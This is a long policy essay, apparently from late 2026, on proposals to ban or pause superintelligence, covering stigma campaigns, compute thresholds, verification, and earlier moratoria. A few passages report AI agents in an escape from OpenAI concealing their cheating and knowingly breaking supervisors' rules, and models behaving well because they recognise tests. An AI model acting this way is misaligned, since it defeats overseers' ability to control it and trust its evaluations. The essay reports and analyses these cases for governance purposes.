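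Miller expected the anger to come from the harm that ordinary AI does. Lawyers, accountants and programmers who lost their jobs would have the education and free time to organise. AI pornography and artificial lovers would disgust both religious conservatives and feminists, and criminals would use AI to kill people. Decades of films had already prepared people to see these harms as part of a pattern.

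The backlash would then work through social standing. Miller envisioned a stigma like that of arms dealers or sex offenders. Parents would disown children who worked in AI, and landlords would refuse to rent to them. AI researchers are used to admiration, so he thought many would leave for other well-paid computing jobs. Investors would treat AI like tobacco or gambling. A large company that owned a small AI laboratory would share its disgrace, and might sell or close it to protect its share price. Cloud providers, banks and law firms would stop serving AI companies for the same reason.

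His examples included behaviour genetics and intelligence research, which he believes stigma slowed considerably by driving away students and grants. He presented the 2023 essay as a prediction but has since argued for stigmatising AI developers as a strategy.

One reader objected that Miller's argument about sex should also have led people to ban the internet and video games. Another thought the short-term benefits of AI would be too large for a backlash to lead to coordinated action. Miller answered that the immense benefits of AGI were a matter of faith, and that other stigmatised fields had also promised a great deal. His answer is weaker now than it was in 2023, because companies now have paying customers for very capable models. The fields in his examples depended mostly on universities and public grants, and few people outside them noticed when the work slowed.

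People angry about deepfakes and unemployment may be satisfied with laws on deepfakes and help for the unemployed, while companies go on building more powerful systems. Florida's measures on AI companions already fit this pattern.

A third reader warned that calling people evil works only once most of the public agrees. Before that, bystanders decide whether the accused or the accuser is the bad person, and a small movement will probably lose. The reader added that the case for taking the danger seriously rests largely on warnings from leading AI scientists, and that stigma would turn those scientists into enemies. The reader would rather blame only the chief executives. Miller replied that most people already worry about AI and only need to learn that they are the majority.

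Miller wrote that governments found it fairly easy to ban chemical weapons after the First World War, but a ban on possessing them took until 1993, and German chemists developed nerve agents in the meantime. He is more persuasive when he says that law and stigma need each other. Police and inspectors may not enforce a ban on AI research very energetically unless they believe the research is wrong.

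In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred argue that a company can call an accident a fixable glitch, but not mass unemployment. They think trade unions could turn workers' anger into an international ban on frontier research. They also expect job losses to come before the worst danger, because AI companies have to launch products to prove the business case they need to attract investment.

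Sterri and Skjelbred's plan depends on sudden job losses. If jobs disappear gradually, governments can ease discontent with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for not learning new skills. They therefore suggest that people who want a ban might have to let automation happen quickly, or even encourage it. They admit that this is "ethically dubious", that unemployment could bring authoritarians to power, and that the plan might backfire if the public found out. Unions would be unlikely to trust allies who had helped put their members out of work.

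The jobs trigger has not clearly arrived, since American unemployment was still low in 2026.

### Signs of stigma in 2026

The spray-can episode shows how stigma can work. A well-known buyer of CFCs publicly gave them up, its competitors did the same, and DuPont risked losing up to a quarter of its CFC business. AI companies have not faced comparable commercial pressure.

Consumers have boycotted one company, but not the technology. In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, at first because OpenAI's president had donated to a political group supporting Donald Trump. It gained strength when OpenAI made a deal with the Department of War just after Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions. Many who left switched to Anthropic's Claude, which rose to the top of Apple's American app chart. The boycott may have rewarded a company for keeping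 two red lines, which helps advocates of red lines, but it did nothing for a ban on superintelligence because the money went to another frontier developer.

There is little sign that investors are ashamed of AI either. Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single round in February 2026. Shareholders at large technology companies have put forward resolutions on AI, but mostly to ask for more information about risks. One such resolution at Apple won over a third of the vote in 2024. In principle, it should be easier to cut off capital to AI laboratories than to oil companies, because the laboratories depend so heavily on outside investors. But Google and Meta can fund a great deal of AI work from their advertising income, which divestment would hardly reduce.

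Stigma's effect on recruitment is harder to judge. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic got a lot of attention, but a few departures don't show that the industry is short of applicants. Employees who object can also stay and make demands, which is a different kind of pressure from the one Miller described.

Local opposition to data centres has had the most tangible effect. By mid-2025 it had blocked or delayed American projects worth tens of billions of dollars, and in December 2026 data centres were one of the main complaints at Extinction Rebellion's march in London. Frontier AI needs very large sites, so delays could slow it and make it more expensive, as they did with nuclear power. But many residents object to higher electricity bills, noise and water use, and would object to any other large industrial building for the same reasons. A company that loses one site can try another town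 or country, or offer to pay for its own power supply.

Falling share prices are even weaker evidence of stigma. Investors may sell AI shares because they doubt the profits will justify the spending, or because borrowing has become more expensive. If stigma were the cause, lenders and customers would give moral reasons for leaving, and the companies with the worst safety records would probably suffer more than the rest.

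## Can the prohibited thing be defined and checked?

To stigmatise building superintelligence, people must be able to recognise it. A legal ban needs a definition that can also be checked, because an inspector has to prove a violation to a company or government that denies it. Campaigners and diplomats have tried to define the prohibited systems by what they can do, by how much computing goes into making them, and by what people let them do.

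### Capability

The Superintelligence Statement is about AI that would outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, though Hardin's press release lowers this to most tasks. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* sets a lower threshold still. It would ban any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. It would also ban systems able to plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment, for example by undermining the US government.

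The strongest public models of late 2026 seem to fall between the definitions in the Statement and the bill. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic disciplines, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Scores are lower on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, about twice GPT-6 Astra's score.

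These models are not superintelligent under the Statement's wording. The professional still did better than Fable 5.2 on most of the freelance projects. Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Fable 5.2 may already be illegal under the Sanders–Casar wording, because a model only has to match humans across a broad range of tasks, not at everything. Anthropic reports that in testing the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into machine-checkable form in 30 hours. A judge who also considered the exam questions and two fifths of the freelance projects could reasonably call that a broad range. Another judge might disagree, because the summary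 of the bill doesn't specify which humans a model has to match, and matching an ordinary adult is much easier than matching a specialist at their own job.

Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, but Fable has added safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while Anthropic reserves Mythos for approved organisations. Under the bill's clause on easy modification, a company probably couldn't make a forbidden model legal by adding safeguards it could just as easily remove.

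The bill's final text may be narrower. Sanders and Casar had not released it when they announced the bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A statement from Sanders's office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, described systems that "surpass human intelligence", which would exclude a model that only equals it. That wording could therefore determine whether the bill bans a product now on sale.

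An inspector enforcing either definition would have to rely mainly on test results, which come late. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the abilities of the finished system, but they concede that nobody can confidently predict those abilities beforehand. A developer acting in good faith might discover the violation only once the model exists. Sanders and Casar would then have a federal agency supervise the model's destruction, but Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. A company could delete every copy and still be unable to convince a foreign government that it had.

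Test results can also mislead. Benchmarks often miss important abilities, and Barnett thinks this makes it hard to turn a score into a level of risk and harder still to set a red line. Models may also hide what they do. More than a thousand agents took part in the escape from OpenAI, and Axios reported that they tried to conceal their cheating while acknowledging to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. Nobody can safely test the ability to disempower humanity, so inspectors would have to infer it from narrower skills such as hacking.

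A developer could stay just within the Statement's limit by leaving a model with one substantial weakness, or by selling several specialised models that together do everything. This might happen even without deliberate effort, because models' abilities are already uneven. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* shows GPT-6 Astra leading on mathematics benchmarks in September 2026 but not on software engineering. The Sanders–Casar wording leaves less room for this, but only by covering models that people already use.

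### Computing power

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues regulates an ingredient instead. Training a model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The agreement sets these limits:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must hand over its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
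- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Nobody may put more than 10²³ FLOP of further training into a model that existed before the agreement.

Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would also have to be housed in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

The cap is strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the cap, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs have passed 10²⁶, a hundred times the limit. People could keep using such models, although training them would have been unlawful under the agreement.

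Suppose somebody tried to reach the cap in secret with 16 H100s, the largest cluster that needs no monitoring. Each chip can perform at most about 1,979 × 10¹² operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that speeds up training. Chips spend some of that time waiting for data, so assume they reach half their top speed, which Scher and colleagues consider realistic but optimistic. The cluster then performs

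16 × 1,979 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

and needs

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years.

It would reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring is supposed to begin, in about a week. In the more precise 16-bit format, everything would take twice as long.

Two years is a fairly good deterrent, but the limit on further training is weaker. A small group could download a powerful open model and, using the same unmonitored cluster, reach the 10²³ FLOP limit on retraining it in 73 days.

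The two-year figure also shrinks over time, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computing. If the computing needed falls by a factor of g each year, then t years after the agreement began, the cluster needs only 2 ÷ gᵗ years to train a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP at the start.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | At the start | After one year | After two years |
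|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2 years | 8 months | 81 days |
| 6-fold | 2 years | 4 months | 20 days |
| 60-fold | 2 years | 12 days | 5 hours |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold, although its results ranged from no gain to fiftyfold. The highest figure comes from MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* and depends partly on subjective weights. After a little over four years at the threefold rate, a developer could match one of today's 10²⁶ FLOP models without breaking the cap. At the sixfold rate, it would take about two and a half years.

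These rates may overstate the danger from small clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits depend on scale, so measured progress may owe more to growing computing budgets than to a steady supply of new ideas. A treaty that stopped those budgets from growing might therefore slow progress too. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing required about sevenfold. Another invention like that could make a cap obsolete before inspectors noticed.

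As a precedent for a FLOP limit, Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A FLOP limit is more awkward because 10²⁴ FLOP produces a more capable model every year, whereas a 150-kiloton bomb is no more destructive now than it was in 1974.

The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the threshold. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes an international agency that could do so. Under the draft agreement, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the change would need approval from the United States and China. But with a lower threshold, inspectors would have to search for smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with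 10,000, but that fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

This is why they also want to restrict research. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, few enough to make this at least conceivable. But Barnett points out that watching human researchers would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research.

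Inspectors would have several ways to check a declared site. Cameras can show whether anybody has moved the chips, and power use and network traffic give clues to what the chips are doing. Inspectors could rerun a declared job to see whether the result matches the reported one. They could also require slow cables between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model.

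Undeclared sites are harder to check. The draft allows inspections at 24 hours' notice, but only if the agreement's Executive Council approves them by consensus. At first the Council would consist of the United States and China, so each could block an inspection on its own territory. Both countries' intelligence agencies would keep watching, but the same kind of veto has held up the killer-robots talks.

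A developer could try to stay under the limit on cluster size by linking small clusters over the internet. This would be illegal, because the agreement counts chips that work together as one cluster, but somebody would have to detect it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents. The paper compares dividing a run among several cloud companies to splitting bank deposits to keep each one below the reporting limit. Those models are small, but a state could afford to train larger ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a run spread over 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, and concludes that even a 30 per cent increase in cost would be well within a government's budget.

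A company can also get round the cap legally, because the cap counts only training and an existing model can be made more capable by letting it work longer on each problem. The draft leaves the use of existing models largely free because, as of August 2025, they did not seem able to speed up AI research very much. A year later, Amodei wrote that AI was already helping to build its successors. If he is right, inspectors would also have to monitor what people do with finished models. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so inspectors might have to search for clusters well below the 16-chip limit.

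Sanders had earlier targeted a much simpler input, new data centres. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in March, would halt their construction until Congress passed protections against AI. Building sites are easy to see, but a company could keep training in its existing data centres or build abroad.

### Function

The killer-robots talks settled on a definition based on function. It covers any weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention, however simple or sophisticated its software, and excludes even highly capable programs that only advise a commander.

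The ban on blinding lasers is partly functional too, because it depends on what a laser is designed to do. An inspector would look for evidence of that purpose in design documents and tests.

Inspectors can learn little from an autonomous weapon's hardware, so they would need the software, the orders and the records of particular attacks, which armies rarely show to outsiders. A government could narrowly avoid the definition of a prohibited weapon by having an operator approve each target in a second or two. It could also buy a weapon that requires human approval and remove that requirement with a software update when a war began.

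The nearest equivalent for frontier AI is a red line on behaviour, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves. Evaluators could put a model in an isolated network and see whether it tries to escape. An escape attempt would be informative, but a model that behaved well might have done so because it recognised the test. Barnett also cautions that some systems that can copy themselves might spread widely without doing much harm, so the rule could cover fairly harmless software.

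Inspectors could more easily check compliance with a duty of human control, since they can find out which accounts an agent may use and who has to approve a training run. As with weapons, the easiest way to evade the duty would be to approve requests without scrutinizing them.

Functional rules have a further limitation if the aim is to prevent superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite the laser protocol as a precedent but point out that it would not stop anyone from testing a blinding laser weapon or making one by accident. A company could likewise obey every rule about what its AI may do while building a system able to ignore those rules.

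### What to put on a placard and what to put in a law

"Superintelligence" makes the best slogan because it describes what people are afraid of, and they can dislike the idea of machines that outperform everyone without a technical definition. It's a poor basis for prosecution, since two competent experts could disagree about whether a given model qualified. An inspector can check a FLOP limit by counting chips and the hours they run, but few people will join a protest for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

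Some functional rules could serve as campaign slogans and also go into a treaty almost unchanged. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is one example, but it would do little to stop a company from training a more powerful model.

To stop that, a law would probably need to combine a capability definition with a limit on inputs, as the draft agreement does. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but nobody could prove in court that a system meets that definition. They add that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to be trying to create it, so a prosecutor would only have to prove that someone had exceeded the limits. The number should sit outside the main text so that a technical body can lower it as algorithms improve.

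This is the most workable legal design available, but it would be awkward for the campaign. People who signed the Superintelligence Statement to prevent machines that surpass all of humanity would get a law against training models with a hundredth of the computing used to train today's largest. Opponents could fairly say that voters had never agreed to that. The landmine campaign did not have this problem, because its posters and its treaty were both about landmines.

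## Banned until proven safe, or banned outright?

During the landmine negotiations of the 1990s, the United States wanted to keep "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. It was in effect making a safety case, that these mines wouldn't injure farmers years later. The Mine Ban Treaty forbids them anyway, because its supporters objected to the weapon itself and not just to its defects.

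Most campaigners against superintelligence want a conditional moratorium, a ban that lasts until a stated condition is met. The mine treaty, by contrast, is a categorical prohibition, with no built-in condition for ending it. Such prohibitions usually rest on the view that using the thing is wrong, so nobody can earn an exemption by showing that it works well. A conditional moratorium is a response to danger, so the developer has to show that the danger has gone, and someone has to judge the evidence.

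A country can leave even a permanent ban. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the mine treaty. They argued that they needed mines, without claiming that mines had become harmless.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at how treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer can end. None of these treaties sets criteria that would void the whole agreement. Most of their exit rules apply to a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its aim. A treaty ban that ends on proof of safety would therefore be unusual, but such bans are common in product regulation. About 90 per cent of the European Union's prohibitions on general-purpose AI are conditional, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power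 Jurisdictions* (2026).

### The texts side by side

| Text | What it covers | Main reason | Who could end it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | All anti-personnel mines | Suffering, mostly of civilians | Each member, for itself | Never, but members can leave |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Nobody was managing the risks | Laboratories or governments | After at least six months |
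| Superintelligence Statement, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | No proof of control, no public consent | Not specified | Not before scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| Sanders–Casar ban, 2026 | Developing or deploying superintelligence | People could not control it | Congress, by changing the law | Never |
| Sanders–Casar pause, 2026 | Systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations | No federal safety rules | A new Department of AI | When the department has staff and rules |

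The 2023 letter proposed a six-month pause during which laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols. It did not make clear what would happen if they had not finished by the end of the pause.

The Statement's supporters want a prohibition "not lifted before" there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably". This is stricter than the common paraphrase, a ban until superintelligence is proven safe. Both conditions are necessary but not stated to be sufficient, so a government could accept that both had been met and still keep the ban. Because of the word "will", scientists would also have to agree that the developers were going to use a safe method, not only that one existed.

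The signatories don't all support the Statement on the same moral grounds. In Hardin's press release, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral", while Stuart Russell describes the Statement as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". Proof of safety would satisfy Russell but might not satisfy Moore.

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar published the text of their bill on 23 September 2026. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill now bans systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, not those that match it, so today's models are more likely to fall outside the ban.

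The pause proposed by Casar and Sanders would start at once for any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a level the largest training runs have already passed. Once the new department had staff and rules, companies would need a charter to build or sell such systems. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

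People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to the one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution.

The permanent ban proposed in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, is justified by a reason that may not last. Sanders says he wants to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control". If engineers learned to control a superintelligent system, that reason would disappear and the ban would remain. The announcement also presents the bill as holding companies to their own promises, but one of its examples, OpenAI's promise to halt development of unsafe technology until safeguards were in place, supports a pause rather than a permanent ban.

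### One safety case under three texts

Suppose a company wants to train a model using 10²⁷ operations and expects it to outperform people in nearly every field. The company presents a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. It has shut down smaller versions thousands of times without a failure. Outside testers have tried and failed to make them misbehave, and nine out of ten independent reviewers find the argument convincing.

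Under the 2023 letter, whether the company could proceed would depend mainly on the date. In the third month of the pause, it would have to wait, however good its evidence. In the seventh month, it could go ahead without the public having a formal say, provided the shared protocols existed and outside auditors agreed that it had followed them.

Nine reviewers are a promising start, but they are not the broad consensus the Statement requires, since thousands of people work in the field. If most of them came to agree, the company would still have to wait until the public strongly supported the project, even with a perfect safety case.

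Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the safety case makes no difference. Training the model would be a crime, and the company's only legal option would be to persuade Congress to change the law. If it chose to build a weaker model that people still beat in most fields, the department would have to decide whether to approve it, so the same evidence would become useful. That model might still be illegal if it could deceive people or modify its own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill bans systems with such "superintelligence precursor characteristics", although Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for.

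The obvious gap in the company's evidence is that it comes from smaller models. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a project make a safety case before passing each of a series of thresholds, but concedes that watertight cases for very advanced models may be impossible until someone has trained them. The developer might have to build the system to prove that it should be allowed to build it. A permanent ban avoids this problem, but it would also forbid a system that really was safe.

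### Who would certify consensus, and how would anyone measure buy-in?

The Statement doesn't name a body to decide when scientists agree. In Shapira's debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute proposed a body like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. A company would measure the benefits and harms of its product, and experts with no financial stake would decide whether it was good for the public. Tegmark thought such a law wouldn't need to define superintelligence.

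His example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, which he wrongly said had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. The true history supports his argument better. The drug harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States, because an FDA reviewer kept refusing to approve it without better evidence.

Dean Ball, the policy analyst who had criticised the Statement, replied that regulators don't usually ask companies to prove a negative. An aeroplane maker has to show that its turbine blades and other parts meet particular standards, not that the plane will never crash. It is not clear what the equivalent would be for a system that can do almost anything. Ball also expected threatened industries to use the regulator to block useful products, for instance by demanding proof that a model wouldn't put people out of work. He feared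 that if only an approved group could build superintelligence to test it, the government would have created a monopoly.

Ball had a point when he told Tegmark that his proposal was a licensing regime rather than a ban. Tegmark answered that it was inspired by the rules for other technologies.

For an international agreement, governments could appoint a council of AI safety experts. Finke points out that the council and the governments might weigh risks differently, for example if one cared more about unemployment and the other more about rogue AI. Companies would also work hard to meet the condition for lifting the ban even if the danger remained, and opponents of AI might work just as hard to keep the ban after the danger had passed. Existing safety institutes could supply some of the experts, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that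 none of the institutes it covered, including those in Britain, Japan and Canada, had enforcement powers.

If "broad" consensus means nearly everyone, a few eminent dissenters could keep the ban in place indefinitely. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last decades. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions, and called them an excuse to stop AI more or less forever. Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, doesn't think anyone can prove that a superintelligence is safe, but he would accept reducing the risk to a tolerable level, which is presumably what most scientists would mean by "safely".

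Experts could also reach consensus too easily by settling for a test that was too weak. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours. Many of them got harmful output on some of the ten test cases, but none did on all ten. When the system's makers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A council that met before the public challenge might have judged the system safer than it was.

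Public buy-in is even less well defined. A government could measure it with a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament, and each might give a different result. It isn't clear what share of people would count as "strong" support, or whether Americans could consent on behalf of everyone else. European shoppers' resistance to genetically modified food suggests that the public may keep objecting long after most scientists are satisfied.

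But companies could also campaign for consent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, remembers hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" so that people would let the company build it. One spectacular cure might do more to win people over than any advertisement, without making the next model safer. That is a good reason to require scientific consensus as well as public consent. The public's veto also checks experts who are too close to the industry.

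A fixed end date is much easier to check. The AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Finke rates fixed time limits high for verifiability but low for accuracy, because the passage of time doesn't show whether the risk has fallen, and developers could spend the wait preparing to race.

Finke's own recommendation is a compromise in which governments would limit the computing power used for training for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If governments couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any government could withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events. This avoids defining safety now, but a government that wanted the limit gone could refuse to agree to any conditions.

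### Four earlier moratoria

**Nuclear tests, 1958–61.** The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the autumn of 1958, when talks on a test ban treaty began in Geneva. They had no binding agreement and no inspections, and each side's restraint depended on the other's. France, which had not promised to stop, tested its first bomb in 1960. In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the United States followed within two weeks.

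The moratorium on nuclear tests had lapsed, but demand for an end to testing continued. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The public was frightened of fallout, and governments could detect such tests from a distance. They couldn't agree on inspections for underground tests, so the treaty allowed those to continue.

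The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The decision was meant to be provisional, and members promised to review it using the best scientific advice and to consider new limits by 1990. The commission's scientific committee then developed a cautious method for calculating catch limits and recommended it unanimously. In 1993 the commission declined to adopt the method, and the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The commission accepted the method the next year but has never used it to reopen commercial whaling.

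By then many governments objected to killing whales at all, even where stocks had recovered. Lifting the moratorium takes a three-quarters majority, so these governments could keep it in place. It has become close to a permanent ban, but Norway and Iceland hunt under formal objections or reservations, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling.

**Gain-of-function research, 2014–17.** These experiments can make viruses deadlier or more contagious. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked researchers to pause existing projects voluntarily. Officials lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for deciding which proposals to fund, although nobody had shown that the experiments were safe. The issue came back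 after the Covid-19 pandemic, and in May 2025 Donald Trump ordered a new pause on dangerous experiments.

In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN investigator, called on governments to halt the testing, production and use of lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on an international framework. He recognised that letting machines decide to kill might be inherently wrong, in which case no technical improvement could justify it, but he asked only for a moratorium. No major military power declared one, so it never began and could neither lapse nor become law. Governments have developed the weapons while discussing the framework.

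In the three moratoria that took effect, the rule for ending them mattered at least as much as the stated condition. Any one nuclear power could end the test moratorium by setting off a bomb. The American government could end the research pause by approving its own procedure. Whaling nations couldn't end the whaling moratorium, even with the scientists' support, because they needed three quarters of the votes.

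The Sanders–Casar pause looks most like the research pause, since it would end when officials had a procedure, not when anyone had shown that advanced AI was safe. A government friendly to the industry could staff the department quickly and write weak rules, while a hostile one could prolong the pause by not hiring people. The Statement has no voting rule, so whoever turned it into law would have to choose one. Something like the whaling commission's three-quarters majority could keep safe AI off the market for decades, but a few governments could use a simpler rule to end the ban early.

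### A wider coalition or a stronger stigma

The Statement's conditions probably won it some supporters. In Continuations' *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, a couple who had held off on earlier appeals to pause AI say they signed this one, which they also describe as a call for a pause. A condition lets campaigners say they oppose recklessness, not progress. Tegmark told Ball that if people could build superintelligence safely in 20 years, they would be much better off using controllable tools until then than racing to build it in three.

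At least one possible ally has been less enthusiastic about the bill for a permanent ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its sponsors but, as Roll Call reported, wanted "a more measured approach". His reluctance may have had little to do with permanence, since the bill also contains a pause, a new department and prison terms.

Ball wrote that if the Statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever", he would have kept quiet. He worried about "until proven safe" because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under that rule. Kokotajlo was surprised, because he assumed the clause was meant to appeal to people like Ball. Mowshowitz suspected that Ball was wrong about how he would have reacted. Still, Ball's position makes some sense, because "until proven safe" sounds like a rule that somebody will have to administer soon, whereas a flat "never" can pass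 as a moral declaration about a distant technology.

A conditional ban also makes stigma harder to build, because it is difficult to make engineers ashamed of a goal that campaigners might later accept. A drug company isn't disgraced by having a medicine in trials, and an AI company under a conditional ban could likewise present its research as progress towards legal superintelligence. The leading developers already say that they are working on safety.

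Campaigners could instead stigmatise going ahead without permission, as people condemn a doctor who tries an untested drug on patients without their consent. That stigma is real but depends on the public trusting whoever gives permission. The whaling case also shows that a conditional ban doesn't rule out moral condemnation, since the belief that whaling is wrong outlasted the shortage of whales, although campaigners against whaling could show people the animals they wanted to protect.

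Not all supporters of the Sanders–Casar bill speak of a permanent ban. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). If most supporters think like Scholz, the permanent wording may be meant mainly to make the ban hard to lift.

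### The bill's prospects

Fortune considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules for AI. The day before the sponsors released the text, Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He remains president after the November midterms, so even a more supportive Congress would need two thirds of both chambers to override his veto.

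Casar also acknowledged the objection that the United States shouldn't pause without an international agreement. Scher and colleagues, who want a global halt, estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements banning superintelligence elsewhere, but the American pause would not depend on them. Some AI executives have made their support conditional on what other countries do. Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would back a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office.

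*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the rivalry between superpowers mathematically and argues that a mutual moratorium can serve a state's own interests. But it concedes that the scope for one is currently limited and that the lack of ways to verify an agreement could be an obstacle.

The bill had no number when Roll Call reported on it, and there is no sign of a hearing or vote since. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, Sanders and Casar will have to introduce it again.

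## What commissioned opinion polls show and whether they move governments

Sanders and Casar's bill needs far more votes than it has, and campaigners hope public opinion will help win them. Like the killer-robots campaign before them, they pay for polls and publish the results alongside their demands. A commissioned poll can be accurate, but the exact question matters because the sponsor chooses what to ask, what people read before answering and which result to headline.

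### Opposition to killer robots

Ipsos asked people online the same question in 2017, 2018 and 2020–21, the last two times for Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Respondents first read that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of lethal autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike current drones. Ipsos then asked how they felt about "the use of such lethal autonomous weapons systems in war".

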